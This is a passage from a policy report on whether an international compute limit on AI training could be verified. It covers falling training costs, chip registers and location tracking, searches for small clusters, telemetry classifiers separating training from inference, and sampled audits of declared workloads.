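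The method is fragile, since one of the lines falls by a factor of 30,000 a year and another by about two. Critics quoted with the full text of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* say that developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, and that recent models get some of their ability by using more compute when they answer. The author's overall estimate is a twentyfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

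A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fits the faster estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. Training the newer model still took a little under 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 18 months on MIRI's assumptions.

#### What the estimates imply for a fixed limit

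If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log R / log g years to fall by a factor of R. The next table shows three cases. After a sixteenfold fall, one H100 can do what 16 do now. After a hundredfold fall, a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP will need only 10²², and 16 H100s can train it in a week instead of two years. After a thousandfold fall, 16 H100s can reproduce in about one year a model that originally took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

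| Yearly fall | What it measures | Sixteenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | Capability across many tests | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | Catch-up, weighted average | 8 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

To keep a fixed level of ability out of reach, a regulator would have to lower the chip limit at the same rate. If that rate is threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Scher and colleagues conclude that any non-draconian verification regime would last only a few years on this trend, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

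Better chips add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing speed a dollar can buy grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. A limit set in H100-equivalents would still hold each owner to the same capacity, but at that rate the price of 16 H100-equivalents would halve in under three years, so more people could afford them.

The uncertainty about how fast training requirements will fall is large enough to affect practical decisions. In 2025, the model that reached a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with the least training compute was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In December 2025, a MIRI author predicted that by September 2026 someone would match that score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could supply that in four and a half months. They would need two weeks at the low end of the prediction's 80 per cent interval and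 nearly four years at the high end.

### Cheap copies and dangerous models

These estimates describe what it takes to reproduce abilities that some model already has, and they don't show that a small cluster will soon produce a dangerous model. If the existing model can be downloaded, a cluster owner who wants the ability doesn't need to train anything, and a limit on training protects nobody. Being able to reproduce an ability with few resources matters most when the ability exists only in models whose developers control access. Epoch AI describes the worrying case, in which frontier models become good enough to help novices build biological weapons, and soon afterwards the novices have enough compute to train such models themselves.

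Catching up is also easier than leading. Followers know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for progress that cuts the cost of existing abilities faster than it extends the frontier, and gives distillation as an example. But distillation requires a teacher model that already has the ability. If a treaty stopped the training of stronger models, small developers would eventually run out of better teachers, and how fast they caught up in 2023–2025 would be a poor guide to what they could do next.

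Large developers may gain more from new methods than small ones do. Gundlach and colleagues tested the claim that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. After adding gains reported elsewhere, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scales, or about 1.5 times a year. They attribute most of the rest to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which bring larger benefits as compute grows. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8 times to 29 times as the performance target became harder.

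*Algorithmic progress in language models* had found scale-dependent gains of this kind negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they ran controlled experiments, while the earlier paper fitted a statistical model to past results. But they extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ and did not test improvements in data or post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI therefore treats their result as suggestive.

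It is also less reassuring about private clusters than it seems. The slow progress was in runs that one chip could finish in an hour. Sixteen H100s working for two or three months can reach 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI calculates from the same results that efficiency at that scale improved by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Small owners would still fall behind companies that can use a thousand times as much compute, and the companies could use their lead to build defences. But the lead alone would not protect against an ability that becomes dangerous once a model reaches a fixed level, however far ahead the companies are.

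The bias towards large runs may result from cheap and plentiful compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty that capped large runs but left research unrestricted could therefore speed up the progress that matters most for clusters below the cap.

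## Registering chips and finding undeclared ones

A state that wants to restrict small clusters first needs to know who has one. It can record new chips at the factory and follow them to their owners, or it can search for chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could keep track of new AI chips even under a very low limit on cluster size, because so few companies make them. They expect the search for existing chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. If a register included every new chip, states would need to search only once, when the rules came into force.

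Their analysis is about technical feasibility and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It also leaves out gaming cards and other consumer hardware.

### From the factory to the first buyer

A modern AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC, which makes almost all the processors, also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale.

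An inspector could therefore check one company's figures against another's. Suppose a design uses five stacks of memory per chip. If the memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks and the packaging plant reported a million finished chips, the plant would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would be faulty and some would be in storage. Faulty parts would hide a gap of 16 chips, but a gap big enough to fill a large data centre would be hard to explain.

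In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an authority would track each chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until someone installed it in a monitored facility. The authority would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and it would halt production at any factory it could not monitor. They consider this sufficient today, since in the worst case states could stop production altogether. They concede that diverting chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs only a few. Secret chip factories would also become more practical if less advanced chips were enough for a violation, but such a factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

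The records first become seriously incomplete when chips are sold. Chip designers sell to server makers and cloud companies, and smaller customers often buy from dealers. Export rules give the US government a record of some chips that go abroad, but not of those that an American dealer sells to an American firm. A register of chip locations could fill this gap, and seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include one. Only two of the eight include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

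For chips not yet in a cluster, MIRI's draft agreement requires states only to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters. A state might comply by requiring dealers to record buyers' names and report repeat buyers. A state that made such an effort would not violate the agreement merely by missing a cluster.

A patient buyer could get around such monitoring by buying 17 H100s one at a time from different dealers, since each purchase would fall below the level that the state had to monitor. (A single newer chip twice as fast as an H100 would be above it.) MIRI expects that few loose chips will remain, but this assumes that states can find the existing clusters, including those with only 20 or 30 chips.

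### Resale, installation and disposal

A register that records only the first buyer goes out of date as servers change hands. If 5 per cent of registered chips changed hands each year without a report, almost a fifth of the entries would list the wrong owner after four years. A state could require the seller to report each transfer, as many countries do for cars. This would be harder to enforce for chips, because police can check a car's number plate on the road, while a chip can sit in a back room where nobody sees its serial number.

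Malaysia shows how chips can go unrecorded between import and installation. The country requires no licence to import AI chips, and it began requiring a permit to send US-made ones abroad only in July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Data centres there also don't have to disclose their end users. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then smuggled them out, Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

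The disclosure law that Johari proposed in November 2026 would cover GPU imports and electricity use. Companies planning a data centre would also have to disclose its operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He later narrowed the plan to GPUs covered by US export controls, The Straits Times reported in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The disclosure duty was still only a plan at the end of November, and the government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

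Collecting import and electricity figures together is meant to reveal when chips have gone abroad, because a data centre without them should use less electricity than its imports imply. Tom's Hardware doubts that this would work without physical audits. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000 watts, but neither necessarily draws that much in use. Processors, storage, networking and cooling add amounts that vary from site to site, and imported chips may wait months for installation. Removing 16 H100s from a hall of 1,000 would cut its power draw by 1.6 per cent, and a temporary drop in workload could have the same effect.

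In colocation, one company runs the building and others install their own servers there. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said the building's operator may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity. A register would need reports from the tenants as well.

An owner could also hide chips by falsely reporting that a server had failed and been scrapped. To check this, the authority would need to see the dead chips or get a certificate from a recycler it trusted. Otherwise, working chips would gradually disappear from the register along with broken ones.

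### Location verification and the US Chip Security Act

Location verification would let an authority check where a chip is without sending anyone to look. A draft of the US Chip Security Act from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), mentions a method based on "pings" to a trusted landmark server. The server, whose position the authority knows, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

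d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, c the speed of light (300,000 km per second) and t the time for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km. A server in Singapore could not receive a reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, in less than 30 milliseconds. Slow connections can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but never nearer.

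The chip also has to prove its identity, usually by signing the reply with a secret key. Otherwise, the owner could leave a cheaper device in Singapore to reply in its place. Each millisecond of unexplained delay can add as much as 150 km of uncertainty about the chip's location, so the method can help show that a chip has not gone to China, but it cannot identify the building it is in.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips (*Chip Security Act*, 2025, from Huizenga's office). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

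Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, is more flexible than the earlier text. Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, then issue a final rule within a year of enactment. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be software that checks location, a periodic audit at the customer's site, or a regular attestation that all the chips are accounted for. An American company making such an attestation would have to keep secure control of the chips throughout, including during repair and disposal. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware.

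The June text would also allow Commerce to record the location and current end user of each covered chip. This comes close to a national register, but it would cover only chips abroad because the text excludes those inside the United States. It would not include a server that an American visual-effects firm bought from an American dealer, for example. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, costing $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences, but they could not trace small clusters one by one.

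In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package. Her account relies on anonymous sources, who said the text had changed little. She describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on chips sent abroad. Both houses still had to pass the package, as they have done every year for half a century.

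On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI chips) to use its tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), but it has announced no penalties for companies that refuse. Nvidia and other companies had previously argued that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. An open-source program on each server sends readings to Nvidia, which estimates the server's location partly from communication delays. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about half a per cent of the frontier AI chips in use worldwide.

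Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works on H100s, but only the two later generations provide cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An owner can also disconnect a private training server from the internet. The missing signal is a useful warning only if the authority already has the chip on a list and expects it to report.

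### Searching for chips already sold

The best public count of existing chips comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

A chip's location is harder to establish than its owner. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million chips, by checking permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

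Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remaining 4.5 million chips could also be traced to owners, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They use this number as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The number is much less reassuring for a regulator of small clusters, because a million chips could fill 62,500 clusters of 16.

Physical searches depend on features that distinguish a data centre from other buildings. The table shows how these features become less distinctive, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The last row applies the same figure to a cluster at MIRI's limit.

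| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Other places with a similar load or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | A small number of large industrial sites |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
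| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |
| 16 | 16 kW | One or two small air-conditioning units | Shops, workshops, restaurants |

#### Why cooling stops being distinctive

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a bigger cluster needs bigger cooling equipment. At 10 MW, operators can economically use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Such a cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of tall towers beside a fairly small building is therefore a good clue that the building houses a cluster.

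A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is too small for cooling towers to be economical, so it uses air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also serve hospitals and mid-size offices. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Even a clear satellite image of such a site may show nothing an analyst could use.

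Koopmanschap and Barten compare this reasoning with the results of Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). At 1 kW per chip, even the two smallest could each power about 500 H100s, more than thirty times MIRI's limit.

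Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn against reading too much into the boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents, which rests on a single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of this size can be detected, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. More effort might reveal them, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Detection could therefore improve considerably for sites with 1,000 chips. A better camera would probably not help find 16 chips, because nothing on the outside of the building would reveal them.

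#### Aircraft, sensors and deliberate hiding

Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building. A foreign state can also refuse them access to its airspace, although a government searching its own territory would not have that problem.

Intercepting network traffic is not promising either, because the chips in a training cluster exchange their enormous amounts of data over cables inside the building. An outside observer might notice the download of a dataset or the upload of a finished model, but the owner can avoid this by carrying the files on a disk. Ground sensors can pick up vibration, fan noise or electromagnetic emissions, but someone has to place them near the suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than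 to search.

All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding the larger one would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and note that some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might generate the power covertly.

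*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a cluster of this size could be hidden underwater. It finds this technically feasible but demanding, and concludes that an operator could more easily disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building. Equipment would arrive in normal shipments, and staff coming and going would not seem unusual. The owner of a single server needs no disguise, because the server can sit in a real office where people do other work.

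### What 16 chips look like on an electricity meter

Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kW, assuming 1 kW per chip including cooling and other overheads. This may be slightly low, since Scher and Thiergart's figure works out at 1.3 kW per chip, or about 21 kW in total. The cluster would consume between 140,000 and 180,000 kWh over a year of continuous use.

Small businesses commonly draw this much power. Four 5 kW electric dryers running at once in a laundrette draw 20 kW, not counting the washing machines. Many American houses have a 200-amp supply at 240 volts, and 16 kW would use a third of it. Cooling the chips would take about as much capacity as the central air conditioner of a large house provides.

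The timing of the demand is more unusual than its size, because a training run continues overnight, when a laundrette would be closed. Utilities with detailed meter readings could search for customers whose use stays high and flat around the clock, as investigators have done when looking for illegal cryptocurrency mining. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and shops with many refrigerators have flat loads too. An owner could also train only during business hours. At ten hours a day, MIRI's example run of 10²² FLOP would take about two and a half weeks instead of one. Solar panels or a generator could keep part of the load off the meter.

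Suppose that a country has a million business premises and that 100 of them contain an undeclared rack. A test of meter data correctly flags 90 per cent of the racks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other premises. It would find 90 racks but also flag about 10,000 premises without one, so inspectors would visit about 111 innocent businesses for each rack they found. That would still be a large improvement on choosing businesses at random, which would take about 10,000 visits per rack. However, privacy law may prevent utilities from handing over the meter data.

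### How an authority could find a private rack

To find a rack of 8 or 16 chips, an authority needs information about a particular person or address. Sales records are the most obvious source. A server with eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, so a firm that bought one openly would probably have an invoice, an insurance policy and an entry in its tax accounts. Investigators could start from a dealer's customer list and ask each buyer where the chips are now. This works best soon after the sale and gets harder each time the server changes owners. It may fail completely if the current owner bought the server second-hand with cash.

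For larger sites, Baker and colleagues suggest looking beyond chip dealers to the companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment. A single rack needs little of this equipment, so an electrician and an air-conditioning company could install everything without knowing what the room was for.

Informants can reveal a cluster of any size, but only if someone other than the owner knows about it. If each such person independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 98 per cent when 200 people know. It falls to 11 per cent when only a firm's six employees know.

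Rewards could raise those odds. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which passed the US Senate and went to the House, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also ban employers from retaliating and require the government to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill covers only illegal exports, so an employee who reported an undeclared server that had never left the country would get nothing. A similar scheme for small domestic clusters would pay little unless the fines were large.

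An inspector who gets into the right room can establish whether the chips are there by counting them and comparing their serial numbers with the register. But an eight-chip server fits in a van, so an owner who hears about the visit in advance can move it. Inspectors also need a reason to choose one address over another, and for a small rack that reason will usually come from a sales record or an informant.

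Neither source is much use unless the owner must declare the chips. Without that duty, the dealer's customer has done nothing wrong by keeping quiet, and an employee has nothing to report. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter a control system through declarations when an agreement begins, with searches for the rest. The visual-effects firm would have little reason to hide its rendering server if registration were cheap and the authority let the firm keep the server. If registration meant moving the server to a monitored facility, as it would above MIRI's limit, even owners with nothing to hide about their work would have a reason not to register.

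## Telling training from other uses of a chip

Suppose the visual-effects firm registers its eight H100s and declares that they render video. The authority now knows where the server is, but to check the declaration, an inspector needs readings from the chips or a record of the data that passes through them. Several groups published tests of such methods in 2026. Most tests used between one and eight chips, which is too few to show what would work in a large data centre but about as many as a private server has.

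### What training does that inference does not

Inference consists of a forward pass, in which data moves through the network layer by layer to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter contributed to it, and an optimizer update, which adjusts the parameters.

The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations in the training formula. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that this is a physical constraint no owner can escape, because training on a given text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. But a power meter doesn't measure how much text a chip processes, and a chip running inference at full load may draw as much power as one that is training while processing more text.

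Training uses more memory than inference. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 112 gigabytes during standard training. The same model needs about 14 gigabytes for inference in 16-bit arithmetic. Both need extra memory for intermediate results, so the amount of memory in use is only a rough guide to which one a chip is running.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic can also help distinguish training from other work. In language model inference, the chip first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode) and spends much of that stage waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Training resembles prefill more than decode. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of inference and similar non-training work on an H100 and calculated the chip's operations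 per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35 per cent, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. They deliberately chose difficult cases, but the result shows that a single snapshot is not enough and a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

When several chips train one model together, each usually works on different text, and they then have to combine their corrections to the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections comes to 14 gigabytes at every step. Chips that answer separate requests with their own copies of a model exchange almost nothing, but if a model is too big for one chip, the chips sharing it have to exchange data during inference as well. In large training runs, power demand rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second.

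The optimizer update can be detected even on a single chip, because it moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this to be the most recognisable part of training. They clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 per cent. The sensor took ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 38,000 readings a second.

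### Classifying work from the chip's own readings

Nvidia's GPUs already send readings on their condition to the host computer through a software interface called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari took nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and the host. Collecting the readings doesn't slow the chip down or expose the model or its data.

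The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. The chips trained a model in 867 runs and ran inference in 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, idle chips and 36 runs of rendering or video processing, the kind of work the visual-effects firm would declare.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the readings into 30-second windows and summarised each one with 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They then labelled each window using a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests and vote on the label. They tested the forest on runs they had not used to build it.

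| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | All windows labelled correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Training windows labelled as training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Other windows wrongly labelled as training |
| Detection of the hardest disguised workloads | 43–87% | Training disguised in ways the classifier had not seen |

As the last row shows, attempts to defeat the monitoring can work, although the classifier improved each time it was trained on examples of them.

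Cutting the window to five seconds lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a monitor could raise an alarm almost immediately.

How well the classifier works on other hardware depends on which chips it was fitted to. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. Transfer to or from consumer cards was much weaker, and a classifier fitted to a gaming or laptop card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. They consider this irrelevant to governance because a regulator can collect data from many GPU models. When they fitted the classifier to eight of their nine GPUs and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on every card, including consumer ones. That answers the objection for Nvidia hardware, which was all they tested, but private owners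 also buy chips from AMD and other makers, and a regulator would have to test those separately.

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once. They list this as a limitation, but it is an advantage in the case of the firm's server. Their classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of training spread over several GPUs in one machine, partly because the exchange of corrections between GPUs is hard to mistake for anything else. It did less well on training that used a single GPU. They call that case "much less important", which is true of frontier models, but an owner can fine-tune a released model on one GPU.

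*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes a verifier built only from recordings of one GPU's power draw while it trained models from Meta's Llama family. The researchers then measured how far other recordings lay from that pattern. Training of Alibaba's Qwen models was close to it. Inference was further away, as was the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary between a match and a non-match. The verifier therefore recognises one family of training methods, and a regulator could not assume that it would detect the training of, say, a model of protein structure.

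### What an alarm is worth

An accuracy of 98 per cent sounds high enough to act on. As with the search of meter data for hidden racks, though, most alarms could be false if few of the monitored chips are training:

share of alarms that are correct = r × p / (r × p + q × (1 − p))

Suppose 10,000 chips are monitored and the share that are training, p, is 1 per cent. With a recall, r, of 99 per cent, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 chips that are training. With a false-positive rate, q, of 3.06 per cent, it also flags 303 of the other 9,900. About a quarter of the 402 alarms are correct.

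| Share of chips training | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their classifier's alarms were correct, but 62 per cent of their runs involved training. Training would presumably make up a far smaller share of runs among private owners who have declared another use, so with the same error rates, a smaller share of alarms would be correct.

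Lowering the false-positive rate would help more than improving recall. If q fell to 0.1 per cent and recall stayed the same, nine alarms in ten would be correct even with only 1 per cent of chips training. Because the classifier gives a probability, a regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before flagging a chip, but it would then miss more training.

The calculation assumes the verifier checks each chip only once. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent per window, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier could instead respond only when, for example, three of five consecutive windows look like training. If errors were independent, this rule would produce a false alarm in about one in 3,700 groups of five windows, compared with one in 33 single windows. Errors probably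 aren't independent, because a rendering job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. A regulator would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on the work that owners actually do.

Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip was training something, not what model or how large, and small training runs would be legal even under MIRI's draft. The verifier can combine the alarms with the number of chips to set a ceiling on how much training took place, but errors add up. If 3.06 per cent of a year were mislabelled as training, that would be 268 hours, in which eight H100s at peak speed could perform 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is about three-quarters of the level at which MIRI would require a report, so a firm could seem to be approaching that level without training anything.

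The boundary between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that classification works only while the two leave distinct traces, and that models increasingly gain ability from extra compute used when they answer. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two. While the model generates its attempts, the chip is doing inference by any physical measure, but a regulator would probably want to count that compute towards the training run.

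### Checking a declared use

It is easier for a verifier to check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared, and this requires no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a sensor on its power cable. He recorded the current during declared work (prefill, decode and idling), fitted a statistical model to those recordings alone, and set a threshold for how unusual a reading had to be before the monitor flagged it.

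The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained undeclared training. In a separate test, Kimpson inserted 188 short episodes of training into declared inference. The monitor detected them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour, so the true rate of false alarms in normal use could be as high as six an hour.

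These alarms show only that the work was undeclared. When Kimpson ran non-AI calculations that he had left out of the declaration, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions rather than an accusation. The visual-effects firm would need recordings of every kind of job it does, and a new rendering program could set off the alarm until an inspector came back to record it. Kimpson tested the declared work of a single small model, so nobody yet knows how well the method works when the list of declared jobs is long and keeps changing.

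Its results also depend on how carefully the verifier makes the recordings. A model based on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Leaving a declared job out of the recordings causes constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But when Kimpson left idle time out of the model and used it to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known training, and making the recordings under conditions in which the owner cannot train.

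#### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

A verifier cannot determine the content of a job from physical readings. To establish what a server computed, the verifier can keep a record of the data that entered and left it and later repeat some of the work. But the data may be secret, and the firm would not want an authority to hold copies of its clients' unreleased footage.

A cryptographic hash gets around this. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash or work out the file's contents from it. An owner who hands over a hash today has therefore committed to the file without showing it to anyone. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centres would work roughly as follows:

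1. A tap on each cable between the cluster and the outside world copies the data as it passes, and the device calculates hashes.
2. The verifier receives the hashes and notes the time. The owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner delivers the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes.
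5. The facility reruns the declared job on the same input and compares the result with the recorded output.

The verifier learns only whether the records match and whether the job was allowed. Optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre, let the owner see everything sent to the verifier and confirm that it consists of hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They cover the recording stage but not the rerunning.

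Rerunning a job exactly is hard because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time, so two runs of the same model can give slightly different answers even when nobody cheats. Baker and colleagues list this among the implementation problems they examine. Faulty hardware can also cause a mismatch. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, warns that an owner could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, while an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every discrepancy as cheating. It calls for the two sides to agree in advance on how to find the cause.

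#### How many samples are enough

The verifier doesn't have to rerun everything. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a share f of workloads is misdeclared, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and all n checks miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of workloads are misdeclared, 300 samples have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Reaching that chance takes roughly 3/f samples, so a share of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000. This number hardly depends on the total number of records, so sampling suits large data centres well. Checking 300 records is little work for a company that handles millions of requests a day.

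A small owner gains less. If the firm runs 1,000 rendering jobs a year, 300 samples mean repeating almost a third of its work. It also matters whether the verifier samples by job or by hours of chip time. Suppose one of the 1,000 jobs was a training run that occupied the server for three months. If the verifier samples by job, f is 0.1 per cent, and 300 samples would probably miss the run. If it samples by chip time, f is 25 per cent, and 11 samples would find the run with a probability of 96 per cent. Sampling by chip time therefore works well against the long runs that a compute limit is meant to stop. Brief fine-tuning jobs remain hard to find either way.

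Deterrence may require less than a 95 per cent chance of detection. The same working draft uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile once the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If 1 per cent of records are false, 69 samples give an even chance of detection, which is enough if the penalty is more than twice the owner's expected gain.

#### Looking for work outside the record

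Sampling tests only the jobs in the record. To find out whether a known chip did anything else, a verifier can compare the energy it used with the energy its declared work should have needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this could reveal. Energy sets a limit on the hidden work:

H ≤ ΔE / e

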